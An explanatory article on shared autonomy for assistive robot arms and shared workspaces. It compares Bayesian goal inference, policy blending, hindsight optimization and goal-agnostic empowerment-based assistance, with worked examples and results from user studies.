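# Inferring a user's goal versus helping without knowing it in shared autonomy

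## The problem of helping someone whose goal is unknown

In shared autonomy, a person and an autonomous system act at the same time toward the person's goal, often through one robot. For example, someone with little use of their arms might eat with the help of a robot arm that holds a fork, which they steer with a joystick. The plate holds a cube of melon, a slice of carrot and a grape. The controller uses cameras to locate each piece and could spear any of them unaided, but it isn't told which one the person wants. If it waits to help until the choice is obvious, the person will already have done most of the steering, but if it commits early, it may move the fork toward the carrot when the person wants melon.

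Steering a robot arm is hard enough to justify helping the user. There are seven quantities to control: the hand's movement in three directions, its rotation about three axes, and the opening and closing of its fingers. A good joystick controls only three at once, so the user has to switch between modes for moving the hand, turning the wrist and working the fingers. For *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (2016), Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa interviewed three people who used such an arm at home every day. Basic tasks such as eating took so many movements that these users often gave up and left them to their caregivers. In a companion test, six able-bodied people used a similar arm to dial a phone, pour water and unscrew a jar. They spent 17.4% of their time changing modes, while the arm stood still, and were not significantly faster at it after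 more than a hundred switches on average. Some users have more limited controls than a hand joystick, such as a chin joystick, a straw they sip and puff on, or a neural implant with a noisy signal.

A system can ask the person for the goal. With three bites of food on a plate, three buttons on a screen might be enough. In an experiment by You and Hauser on a complicated simulated motion problem, people preferred to click on the goal and leave the rest to the machine. Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trajectron V2*, take two obstacles to asking from earlier research. A wheelchair driver often can't report a path at the outset because they settle on one only as people and furniture come into view. And some users find it exhausting or impossible to state a goal, for instance when a brain interface is their only way to communicate. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive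 Teleoperation*, add that inferring the goal from the person's motion is often faster than using a menu, and lets the person switch to another object halfway without announcing the change. Choosing from a menu can also leave the user with less control. Herlant and colleagues cite work in which systems that only let users pick from preset goals were easy to operate but often left them less satisfied.

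In a shared workspace, the person's goal is also hidden, but the person and robot have separate bodies and act on the same surroundings. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person trying to walk down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person. If it clears the path, the person still does the walking, and a robot that does the job badly has at worst put a box in the wrong place. With a shared arm, however, the person and the controller move the same fork, so any motion the controller adds is motion the person did not command.

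### From joystick pushes to a belief

In decision theory, the *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is the position of the arm. An *action* here is one small command, such as a velocity for the next fraction of a second, and a *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *cost-to-go* is the expected total cost, such as time or effort, from the present state until the person reaches the goal. If the cost is time, and the fork is four seconds from the melon and six from the grape, those times are the two costs-to-go. When the goal is known, the best action is the one with the smallest sum of its own cost and the cost-to-go from the state it leads to.

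For an unknown goal the system needs something more. It starts from a *goal set*, the list of goals that it treats as possible, and keeps a *belief*, its current probability for each of them. It also needs a *user model*, an assumed rule for how a person with a given goal chooses inputs. The usual assumption is that better inputs are more probable, so someone who wants the melon on the left mostly pushes left but sometimes, through tremor or a detour, pushes elsewhere. Bayes' rule then says how an input changes the belief:

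new belief in goal *g* ∝ P(input | state, *g*) × old belief in goal *g*

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After the multiplication, the system rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the three bites start out equally likely and the person pushes left. The user model gives this input a probability of 0.8 if the goal is the melon, 0.4 if it is the carrot in the middle, and 0.2 if it is the grape on the right.

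| Bite | Old belief | P(left push, given this bite) | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melon (left) | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.57 |
| Carrot (middle) | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.133 | 0.29 |
| Grape (right) | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.14 |

A second left push with the same probabilities raises the probability that the goal is the melon to 0.76. But if the melon and carrot lie side by side, straight ahead of the fork, a forward push is equally probable under both goals. The common factor cancels, and an evenly split belief stays even however often the person pushes forward. The inputs start to favor one goal only when the fork is close enough for the directions to the two bites to differ.

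The controller partly determines the path of a shared arm. If it infers the person's goal from that path, it will assign more probability to whatever goal it has already been steering toward. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) avoids this by computing the goal probabilities from the person's inputs alone.

Their paper also formulates the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of how to act well over time without seeing the full state. Any part of the state may be hidden in a POMDP, but Javdani and colleagues assume that the robot's state is known and only the goal is hidden. The full state is then a pair, robot state and goal. Actions change the robot's state but not the goal, and the person's inputs serve as the observations. Unusually for a POMDP, the cost of an action may depend on the person's latest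 input. This lets them penalize the system for departing from the person's command, since earlier work suggested that people like to stay in charge. They also assume that the person steers as if there were no assistance, which simplifies the problem but is surely false for people who have had time to get used to the arm.

Solving the POMDP would mean finding, for every possible belief, the action with the lowest expected total cost. This is generally intractable, so practical methods take shortcuts, which differ most in what the arm does while the belief is still spread over several goals.

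### Predict first, then help

In the simplest shortcut, predict-then-act, the system waits until one goal is probable enough, then assists for that goal alone. This reduces assistance to an ordinary planning problem, but the user must steer without help until the threshold is reached. Javdani and colleagues point out that predicting a single goal can be difficult or even impossible in a cluttered scene.

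In a later user study of robot-assisted feeding, the predict-then-act system was helping for only 31% of the time, and its confidence took an average of 29.4 seconds to first reach the threshold. That is a long time for a user to steer toward a piece of food that the system could have fetched. Designers could lower the threshold, which would bring help sooner but send the fork to the wrong bite more often.

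Blending softens the switch. The system executes a weighted mix of the user's command and its own, a scheme that Dragan and Srinivasa set out in 2012 and developed in a journal article, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). At each moment the arm moves to

(1 − α)*U* + α*P*

where *U* is the position that the user's input asks for next, *P* is the position that the system predicts the user would want, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the system's share. At α = 0 the user steers alone and at α = 1 the machine does. Predict-then-act is the special case in which α sits at 0 and jumps to 1 at the threshold.

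To get *P*, the system first has to pick a goal. The simplest method in the 2012 paper uses only the current input and picks the nearest goal. This fails whenever the person must pass one object to reach another, so the paper also gives a method with memory, which compares the most efficient route from the start to each goal with the most efficient route that also passes through the user's current position. If passing through that position is a long detour on the way to a goal, the user is probably not heading there.

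The weight α should then increase with the system's confidence. One measure of confidence in the paper is *c* = max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*), where *d* is the distance to the predicted goal and *D* is the cutoff beyond which confidence is zero. With a cutoff of 40 centimeters, confidence is 0.25 at 30 centimeters from the melon and 0.75 at 10. The designer chooses how α depends on *c*. Timid assistance keeps α small even when confidence is high, while aggressive assistance makes it large even when confidence is low. Dragan and Srinivasa had eight people steer a robot to grasp one of two objects, always the farther one. Aggressive assistance did better on hard tasks, and opinions were split on easier ones. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that task difficulty explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether people want autonomy, since You and Hauser tested a hard task and Kim and colleagues, whose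 users preferred manual control, tested an easier one.

Averaging the user's command with the controller's can cause a collision even when each command is safe on its own. In an example from Song and colleagues, the user steers right to pass an obstacle while the controller plans to pass it on the left, and the average of the two commands can lead straight into the obstacle. A controller that treats every disagreement as joystick noise will also overrule a user who has changed their mind.

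This recipe is still in common use. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes it as the standard pipeline, in which the system updates its belief by Bayes' rule after each input, takes the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals as its confidence, and uses that gap to set its share of the command. This version averages the robot's commands for all the goals, weighted by the belief, before mixing in the user's command. With the numbers in the table, the gap would be 0.29 after one push and 0.57 after the second. The user normally sees none of this. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes standard systems as silently assisting toward the most likely goal, and *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) notes that users who cannot see the belief may be unsure how the robot has interpreted their input.

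### Older aids that need no goal

Engineers were helping operators long before anyone computed a belief over goals. In 1963 Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank from imprecise operator input. Two later kinds of aid are still common. A *potential field* treats obstacles as if they pushed the robot away, so an operator who steers too close feels or sees the arm veer off. A *virtual fixture* is a force or position signal that software generates to limit or guide the operator's movement. Abbott, Marayong and Okamura (2007), in *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation*, compare it to a ruler, which makes a hand-drawn line straighter and faster to draw. They describe guidance fixtures, which keep a tool near a chosen path or surface, and forbidden-region fixtures, which keep it out of places where it could do harm, for example in surgery.

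Neither method needs to know the person's goal, but they mostly correct motion that the person already supplies. Abbott and colleagues favor fixtures that pass on the part of the user's force along the preferred direction and damp the rest, because such a device stays still when the user does nothing. That suits a surgeon, whose hand supplies every movement of the tool, but it does little for someone whose joystick is in translation mode when the fork also needs to tilt. There is no wrist command to correct, so the wrist does not turn until the person changes modes. An obstacle-repelling field can add motion of its own, but only away from things, so it does not bring the fork closer to the melon.

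Guidance along a path helps more, but only if someone has already chosen the right path, which requires knowing the goal. When Abbott and colleagues asked people to leave the guided path to reach a target beside it, people had to push against the guidance, and they took longer when it was stronger.

### Two answers

One approach is to act on the current belief about the goal instead of waiting for certainty. The system computes how good each possible action would be for each goal in the goal set, then picks an action that does well on average, weighted by each goal's current probability. *Hindsight optimization* is the leading method of this kind. When melon and carrot lie side by side, moving forward lowers the cost-to-go for both, so the fork can start moving before it is clear which bite the person wants. *SAPS* (2026), a paper on steering pretrained robot policies by hand, still presents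 this approach as the alternative to blending. The approach requires a goal set, a user model and a way to compute costs for every goal. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) divides the work for assistive arms into three connected problems: finding the likely goals in the current scene, inferring which of them the person has, and turning that goal into motion. It stresses the first, because the robot reasons only about goals in the set.

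The other answer, goal-agnostic assistance, needs no goal set and makes no explicit estimate of what the person wants. Du and colleagues propose that the system should instead increase the person's ability to affect the world, which they measure as *empowerment*. In their example, a robot operates four doors, and the person wants to go through door C. A robot that infers goals mistakes the target for B, whereas one that computes empowerment opens both B and C because the person can then reach more places. It leaves A and D closed because the person does not fit through A, and D leads to the same place as C. The person then walks through C.

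## Inferring the goal and acting on the whole distribution

A system that infers a belief over the person's possible goals and acts on all of it can help from the start, because one action can serve several goals at once. The fork has to come forward, for example, whichever bite the person wants. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues point out that confident prediction may be impossible until the person has almost reached the goal, when little is left to help with. Acting on the whole belief also requires no threshold at which help switches on. As the person's inputs accumulate, the belief concentrates on one goal, and the chosen action gradually becomes the one a planner would pick if it knew the goal.

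*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), written mostly with software assistants in mind, also argues that a designer who programs assistance case by case has to foresee every case. A system with a model of the task, a model of the user and a list of possible goals can compute whether help would be worthwhile, and which help would be best, in situations the designer didn't foresee, as long as the models are reasonably accurate.

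### From costs to a user model

The worked example of the left push simply assumed that it had a probability of 0.8 under one goal and 0.2 under another. Javdani and colleagues derive such numbers from costs. Each goal *g* has a cost function *C*_g(*x*, *u*), the cost to the user of giving input *u* when the robot is in state *x*. It could be one unit for every moment that the hand is still far from the goal. A sequence of states and inputs, written ξ, costs the sum of its steps. The *maximum-entropy user model* then makes the probability of a sequence fall exponentially with its cost:

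p(ξ | *g*) ∝ exp(−*C*_g(ξ))

Every extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. A short detour is therefore a little less likely than the direct route and a long detour much less likely, but no route is impossible. Among all distributions with the same average cost, this one has the highest entropy, so it makes the fewest further assumptions about how the person behaves. Ziebart and colleagues, who developed the model, derived it by minimizing the worst-case prediction error and showed how to learn the cost function from recordings of people doing the task.

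The system has to interpret each push as it comes, long before the sequence is complete, and the probability of a push depends on everything that could follow it. Nobody can list all those continuations. But since costs add up step by step, the computation can run backwards from the end of the task:

*Q̃*_g(*x*, *u*) = *C*_g(*x*, *u*) + *Ṽ*_g(*x*′)

*Ṽ*_g(*x*) = softmin over *u* of *Q̃*_g(*x*, *u*)

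p(*u* | *x*, *g*) = exp(*Ṽ*_g(*x*) − *Q̃*_g(*x*, *u*))

Here *x*′ is the state that the input would produce under direct control. The soft minimum of a function *f* is −log ∫ exp(−*f*), which includes every option but gives the most weight to those with the lowest values. Suppose the person can push left, forward or right, and these pushes have soft costs *Q̃* of 2, 3 and 4 if the goal is the melon. The soft minimum is then 1.59, and the pushes have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the goal is the grape on the other side, the costs are reversed and the left push has a probability of 0.09. One left push therefore favors the melon over the grape by a factor of about seven.

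Bayes' rule combines the pushes:

p(*g* | inputs so far) ∝ p(*g*) × p(*u*₁ | *x*₁, *g*) × p(*u*₂ | *x*₂, *g*) × …

Many earlier predictors, including the route comparison of Dragan and Srinivasa, don't use the individual inputs. They infer the goal from the arm's starting and current positions, favoring goals for which that would be a sensible route. This is valid as long as each position results from the user's previous input. Once the robot is helping, that is no longer true, and the robot's own steering would count as evidence of what the user wants. In the product that Javdani and colleagues use, the robot's motion affects only the states *x* in which the system interprets later inputs. If the user lets go of the joystick and the arm drifts forward on its own, the belief about the goal doesn't change.

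### Averaging costs instead of choosing a goal

With the belief in hand, the system still has to choose an action. Ideally it would find the one policy that does best on average over the goals:

*V*(*b*) = min over policies of E_g[cost of the policy if the goal is *g*]

E_g is the average over goals, weighted by the belief *b*. The policy has to be the same for every goal because the system doesn't know the user's goal. It can treat a person who wants melon differently from one who wants grape only after their inputs have differed. Searching through all such policies makes the problem intractable.

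Hindsight optimization swaps the minimum and the average:

*V*_hindsight(*b*) = E_g[min over policies of the cost if the goal is *g*]

Now each goal gets its own best plan, as if someone had already revealed it, and the system averages the costs of these plans. Every plan is an ordinary planning problem with a known goal. To choose a single action *a* while the user gives input *u*, the system applies the same swap from the next step onwards:

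*Q*(*b*, *u*, *a*) = E_g[*Q*_g(*x*, *u*, *a*)] = Σ_g *b*(*g*) *Q*_g(*x*, *u*, *a*)

*Q*_g is the cost of taking action *a* now and acting optimally for goal *g* from then on. The system takes the action with the lowest average *Q*_g over the distribution of goals. Fern and colleagues use the same rule, under the name QMDP, for their assistants.

The swapped quantity is a lower bound on the true cost. For any one goal, a plan made for it costs no more than a policy that has to serve all the goals, and averaging over goals preserves the inequality. The gap can be large. Suppose the fork is halfway between the melon and the grape, 10 centimeters from each, and the system considers both equally likely. The hindsight estimate is 10 centimeters of travel, the distance to whichever bite is right. A system that never received another input would have to guess. A right guess would take 10 centimeters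 of travel and a wrong one 30 (10 out and 20 back), so the average is 20. The true cost lies between 10 and 20 centimeters, depending on how soon the person pushes to one side. But the system only needs to compare actions, so underestimating all their costs by the same amount doesn't affect its choice. The underestimate can change the choice when one action would reveal more about the goal than another.

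Hauser's earlier planner for assisted teleoperation also acted on the entire distribution, but it planned on the opposite assumption, that no further information would arrive, and replanned when the belief changed. To keep the computation fast, it measured cost as squared distance, which pulls the plan toward the average position of the goals. Javdani and colleagues can use any cost for which they can compute a cost-to-go.

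They give two ways to compute *Q*_g. One is to simulate a future in which person and robot both act, with the user model supplying the person's inputs. The other, which they chose for their grasping study, is to assume that the user stops giving input and the robot finishes the task alone. The cost-to-go then often has a simple formula, such as the remaining distance divided by the speed. A mistake in the user model can still distort the belief, but it no longer affects the costs. This method is inconsistent, because it computes the belief as if the person steered without help and the costs as if the robot finished alone. The inconsistency is tolerable mainly because the system takes only one small action before recomputing everything.

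An object can usually be grasped in more than one way. Javdani and colleagues call each acceptable grasp pose a target, and in one of their illustrations a ball has 16. When assisting, the system uses the minimum cost-to-go over an object's targets, since the robot can take whichever grasp has the lowest cost. When predicting the person's goal, it uses the soft minimum, since the person may be heading for any of the grasps. If two grasps of a cup have costs of 4 and 6, the minimum is 4. If the same numbers are soft costs, the soft minimum is 3.87. Javdani and colleagues prove that taking the minimum and soft minimum over targets is exact when the robot's motion is deterministic, so the system can solve each grasp pose separately and combine the answers.

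### Three bites and one push

Suppose the three bites are in a row 20 centimeters ahead of the fork, with the carrot in the middle, the melon 10 centimeters to its left and the grape 10 centimeters to its right. The cost is the distance left to travel. Moving one centimeter straight ahead brings the fork one centimeter closer to the carrot and about 0.89 centimeters closer to each of the other two. The table gives the average distance saved per centimeter of movement, first with equal belief in the three bites and then after one left push. As in the earlier example, the push changes the belief to 0.57 for the melon, 0.29 for the carrot and 0.14 for the grape.

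| Direction of a small movement | Saved with equal belief | Saved after one left push |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 12° to the left | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Directly at the melon (27° to the left) | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Directly at the grape (27° to the right) | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Before any input, the best movement is straight ahead, which is nearly as good as what the system would do if it knew the goal. After the push, the best direction swings 12 degrees to the left, a little under halfway to the melon. A second push with the same probabilities would swing it to about 19 degrees. A predict-then-act system with a threshold of, say, 0.8 would still be doing nothing.

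These figures cover only the robot's contribution. In the grasping study, Javdani and colleagues added a penalty equal to the squared difference between the robot's action and the user's command. For a small step, the action with the lowest total cost is then the user's command plus a push in the direction that reduces the average cost fastest. The user's left push therefore moves the fork directly and also changes the robot's belief about the goal.

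When the fork is between two bites, one on each side, moving toward one means moving away from the other. If the robot considers both bites equally likely to be the goal, its assistance toward one cancels its assistance toward the other, and it adds nothing. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, it assists toward the more likely bite at 0.4 of full strength. In this case, hindsight optimization behaves like blending that uses the difference between the two probabilities as its confidence. The two methods differ when the goals lie in roughly the same direction. If the goals are equally likely, that confidence is zero, so blending gives no help, while hindsight optimization gives nearly full help.

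### Why the system never probes

Hindsight optimization assumes that the goal will be known at the next step, so it assigns no value to finding it out. If a fork is stuck between melon and grape, for example, the system won't move it slightly toward the melon to see whether the person objects, or display a question on a screen to learn which one they want.

Javdani and colleagues reply that the user supplies joystick inputs continuously, so the system gets information without seeking it. They cite work on robot manipulation in which QMDP did about as well as methods that plan to gather information. They also expect that people would be frustrated by a machine that kept consulting them, and they consider it an advantage that their system will never oppose the user just to see what happens. Fern and colleagues similarly argue that people pursuing a goal often reveal it in their first few actions,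 even if the assistant does nothing.

Fern and colleagues found some evidence for this in a computer game they built. The player crosses a grid of 49 cells to fetch items such as wood, food or gold. Each cell has four doors, and the player must open a door before passing through it. After each move, the assistant may open one door. Twelve graduate students played with an assistant that applied the average-cost rule, and it saved them 55% or 51% of their actions, depending on how it approximated the costs. Opening doors at random would have saved about 25%. Even an assistant that knew the goal would have saved only 78%, because the player always had to open the first door alone. Players also liked that the assistant tolerated their roundabout routes.

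Fern and colleagues then had the assistant plan further ahead, so that it could take account of how its belief would change. They tested this with simulated players whose behavior was learned from the students. Looking three steps ahead raised the savings from 54% to 62%, but the computing time per action rose from 0.03 seconds to 2.6. Some of that gain may come from better planning in general rather than from better information. The delay might be acceptable for a program that suggests folders, but it would be too long for a robot arm that needs a new command every fraction of a second.

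The reply from Javdani and colleagues is weaker when the assistance is good enough that people stop steering. Someone who is happy with where the arm is going may let it continue. Their lack of input probably means approval, but under this method it leaves the belief about their goal unchanged. Fern and colleagues also concede that some goals cannot be inferred quickly, and that an assistant then has to plan more than one step ahead.

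### How hard a hidden goal can be

In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) analyze how hard this problem can be. In their *hidden-goal Markov decision process*, a person and an assistant take turns acting, and the assistant sees everything except the person's goal, which stays fixed. The assistant is therefore in one of several fully known worlds but doesn't know which. In the worst case, this is not much easier than a general POMDP. Fern and Tadepalli prove that deciding whether an assistant can achieve a given average reward is PSPACE-complete, even when the outcome of every action is certain. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for solving one.

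Fern and Tadepalli's proof translates a logical formula into an assistance problem whose possible goals are the formula's clauses. The assistant sets some of the variables and the person sets the rest at random, so the person's behavior reveals practically nothing about the goal until it is too late. They call such cases pathological. Someone steering a fork toward a piece of melon reveals far more about their goal. The theorem explains why designers need approximations, but it gives no reason to think that hindsight optimization does badly on ordinary tasks.

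Fern and Tadepalli get a much more encouraging result for a restricted class, *helper-action* problems. At each step the assistant proposes one action. The person accepts it whenever it suits the goal, which earns one point, and otherwise ignores it without penalty. The assistant's *regret*, the reward it loses by not knowing the goal, therefore equals the number of rejected proposals. They study a simple rule in which the assistant considers the goals not yet ruled out, adds up the probabilities of those each action suits, and proposes the action with the highest total.

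Every rejection at least halves that remaining probability. If the proposed action suited goals holding half of it or more, the rejection rules all of those goals out. If it suited less than half, the action the person took instead also suits less than half, because the assistant had proposed the action that suited the largest share. After *n* rejections, at most 1/2ⁿ of the original probability remains. The true goal is never ruled out, so a goal with an initial probability of 1/8 can cause at most three rejections. With 1,000 equally likely goals there can be at most nine. Averaged over goals, the number of rejections cannot exceed the entropy of the initial distribution, which is the average of log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is a goal's initial probability. For a diner who wants melon 90% of the time and carrot or grape 5% each, the limit is an average of 0.57 rejected proposals per bite. Fern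 and Tadepalli also construct a problem in which every assistant has a regret of at least half the logarithm of the number of goals, so in general no rule could do much better than theirs.

They also prove that the simple rule is exactly optimal if the person has only one acceptable action in each situation for each goal. The person's next move is then the same whatever the assistant proposes, so the assistant learns as much from a proposal made purely to help as from one made to test the person.

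These guarantees suit a program that suggests folders, where a bad suggestion does no harm. They don't carry over to a shared arm, because the person has to bring the fork back after a wrong movement. They also assume that the person is competent without help and always accepts good help. Fern and Tadepalli had no comparable guarantee for hidden-goal problems in general, so experiments are needed to find out whether hindsight optimization helps on a real arm.

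### Grasping, feeding and gift wrapping

The three main user studies, published between 2015 and 2018, all used small goal sets. In the first, Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimization with blending. Ten people, all with experience in robotics but new to this system, used two joysticks to steer a robot arm toward a canteen, a block or a cup. One joystick moved the hand horizontally, the other moved it vertically, and a button closed the fingers. Each person grasped each object once with each method, and half began with blending. Both methods used the same predictor, so any difference between them had to come from how they acted on the prediction.

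People finished significantly faster with hindsight optimization than with blending (p = 0.006) and gave significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021). The advantage was greatest in the trials that took longest with blending. One reason is that hindsight optimization helped from the start, while the blending system measured its confidence by the distance to the nearest target and gave no help at the starting position. A blending system with a different measure of confidence might have performed closer to hindsight optimization.

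People leaned toward blending, even though hindsight optimization was faster. Javdani and colleagues had expected the opposite, since earlier studies had found that satisfaction rises as tasks get quicker, even when users give up some control. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their willingness to use blending at 4.9 on average, against 4.1 for hindsight optimization. When asked to choose between the two on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), they averaged 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant with ten people, so the study supports no firm claim about preference. Participants also reported feeling more in control with blending. They recognized that hindsight optimization was quicker, but one who said so still disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

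The recorded movements suggest why people disagreed. Some who preferred hindsight optimization had changed how they steered, letting the robot do most of the work and giving input only to correct it. One gave no input along one axis in any of the three trials, because the robot was already moving toward all the objects in that direction. People who preferred blending often steered against the robot. In the example that Javdani and colleagues plot, the user's inputs sometimes opposed even the assistance that the robot would have given had it known the true goal, so better inference could not have fixed the conflict. The user and the robot differed in how they moved to reach the object, which suggests the problem was the cost function. It was a simple function based on distance and did not even account for collisions. Javdani and colleagues suggest learning a separate cost function for each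 user. More practice might also help, since one participant disliked hindsight optimization at first and came to prefer it slightly.

Javdani and colleagues compared four control methods with 23 people in the feeding study, where predict-then-act gave no help most of the time. In the journal version, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Collaboration* (2018), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues conclude that their method reaches goals faster and with less user input than predict-then-act.

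The gift-wrapping study, *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization* (Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues, 2016), applied the method in a shared workspace, where the system infers what the person is about to do largely to stay out of the way. In a test with 28 participants, the study reported fewer collisions between person and robot, and less idle time for the person, than with predict-then-act. The collision result fits the argument for using the whole distribution, because a robot that commits to one prediction doesn't account for the other places where the person might reach.

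The evidence on idle time is weaker. The study also included a robot that worked through its goals in a fixed order, whatever the person did. In the fuller analysis of 2017, hindsight optimization reduced idle time significantly only compared with this fixed-order robot, not compared with predict-then-act. The whole task also took longer with hindsight optimization, perhaps because a robot that keeps giving way to the person takes longer to finish its own share.

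## Increasing what the person can do, whatever the goal

Hindsight optimization can handle uncertainty about which goal on a list the user has, but it relies on the list and on a user model that turns inputs into a belief about the goal. People who favor goal-agnostic assistance doubt both. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, point out that people often pursue their own goals badly, and that they may change their minds or not know what they want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) cites earlier arguments that observers can't determine a person's goals at all.

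A system that infers the wrong goal can leave the person worse off than one that does nothing. A robot that moves heavy blocks for someone may set one down on the spot they want to reach. But clearing a hallway helps someone whether they are heading for the kitchen or the front door, so the robot doesn't have to know which. Du and colleagues also want machines to add to human abilities instead of replacing them. Because the person still does the walking, they can turn around halfway without correcting the robot's estimate of their goal. Myers and colleagues compare the assistant to a good parent, who gives a child the means to make important decisions without prescribing the outcome.

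Clearing a path can have side effects, though. The robot might move the box out of the hallway and leave it in front of another door. To tell whether a move helps on balance, the robot needs a measure of everything the person can do afterwards.

### Counting options in bits

The measure comes from research on animals and robots acting alone. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a quantity that would be worth increasing for any creature in any surroundings. They had noticed that having more moves available generally helps in the board game Othello, and that money and social status also widen a person's choices. They summed up their advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

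Counting the available actions isn't enough, because a hundred buttons that all do the same thing give no control. Klyubin and colleagues therefore use *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

I(*A*; *S*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*)

Here *A* is the action and *S* is the state that follows. H is entropy, the average of log₂(1/*p*), which also set the limit on rejected proposals for helper-action problems. H(*S*) is an observer's uncertainty about *S* before seeing the action, and H(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it.

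Suppose a powered wheelchair is at a T-junction and its driver is equally likely to push the joystick left or right. Before the push, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about where the chair will go. If the joystick always works, seeing the push removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between the push and the chair's direction is one bit. If the chair goes the wrong way after one push in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after the observer sees the push, and the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits. If a cart blocks the left passage and the chair goes right whatever the driver does, the mutual information is zero.

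Mutual information depends on what the driver happens to do. A driver who always pushes left reveals nothing by pushing left, even with both passages open. To measure what the driver *could* do, Klyubin and colleagues take the maximum over all possible ways of choosing the actions:

empowerment(*s*) = max over p(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) of I(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ; *S*ₙ | *s*)

The next *n* actions are *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, where the designer chooses *n*. The present state is *s*, and *S*ₙ is the state after the last action. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel. For a telephone line, it is the most information that the line can carry from speaker to listener. Here the channel is the world, with the person's actions as its input and their later state as its output. The probabilities p are used only to compute the maximum, and the agent doesn't have to choose actions according to them. The definition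 assumes that the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and can't react to what happens along the way.

When each action has only one possible outcome, H(*S* | *A*) is zero and empowerment is log₂ of the number of different states the agent can reach. In one example from Klyubin and colleagues, an agent on an infinite grid can move to any of the four neighboring cells or stay where it is.

| Steps | Possible action sequences | Cells within reach | Empowerment in bits |
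|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 |

Most of the 3,125 sequences end in the same cells as others, so they add nothing to empowerment. An immovable box beside the agent lowers five-step empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits, or 58 cells, because it blocks some routes. If the agent can push the box, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because outcomes then differ in the box's final position as well as the agent's.

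That gain disappears if the agent can't perceive the box. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as a measure of both an agent's control over its surroundings and its ability to sense that control. *Empowerment*, the other 2005 paper by Klyubin and colleagues, gives the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feeling in the hands counts too. The designer of an assistant likewise has to choose what counts on the person's behalf. If the state includes only the position of the fork, the robot gets no credit for turning the plate to bring the melon within reach.

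### Rewarding a robot for the person's options

Klyubin and colleagues had an agent's own empowerment in mind. In *AvE*, short for Assistance via Empowerment, Du and colleagues use the person's empowerment to train a separate assistant. They train it by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and gradually learns a policy that earns a high total reward. The reward at each step is

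*R* = *R*_original + *c*_emp × (the person's empowerment in the current state)

*R*_original covers the robot's objectives that don't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. The nonnegative weight *c*_emp sets how much the person's options count relative to those objectives. The assistant has no model of how the person chooses actions. Its learning algorithm treats the person's movements as part of how the surroundings change.

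On a grid, Du and colleagues estimate empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. The method assumes that the person can step into any free neighboring cell, but makes no assumption about where they want to go.

Suppose a person has blocks on all four sides and can't move them. The person can reach only the cell they are in, so their empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero. If the robot shifts one block to any free neighboring cell, the person can reach four cells within two steps, and their empowerment rises to two bits. The reward therefore favors letting the person out, even though the robot doesn't know where they want to go. This always worked in Du and colleagues' simulations, though the person took more steps than with correct goal inference.

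### Variance instead of a count

Few real tasks take place on a small grid. When positions and speeds vary continuously, almost every simulated future ends in a slightly different state, so counting distinct states is meaningless. Better estimates of empowerment exist, but Du and colleagues judged them too slow for an assistant that has to learn while a person is using it. They measured how spread out the final states are instead. From the current state, a simulator runs several futures, each with the same fixed number of random actions. The program puts all the numbers describing the final states into one list and computes their variance, which replaces empowerment in the reward.

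Du and colleagues checked the variance against the known empowerment of a pendulum. Both were highest when the pendulum was upright, where a small push can send it either way, and comparatively low when it had too little energy to swing over the top.

Mutual information subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The shortcut uses the variance of the final states without this subtraction, so spread that would have occurred whatever the person did also raises the estimate of their control. Du and colleagues therefore assume that noise is about equally large in every state and small compared with the effect of the actions. The missing term is then roughly the same everywhere and doesn't change which states score highest.

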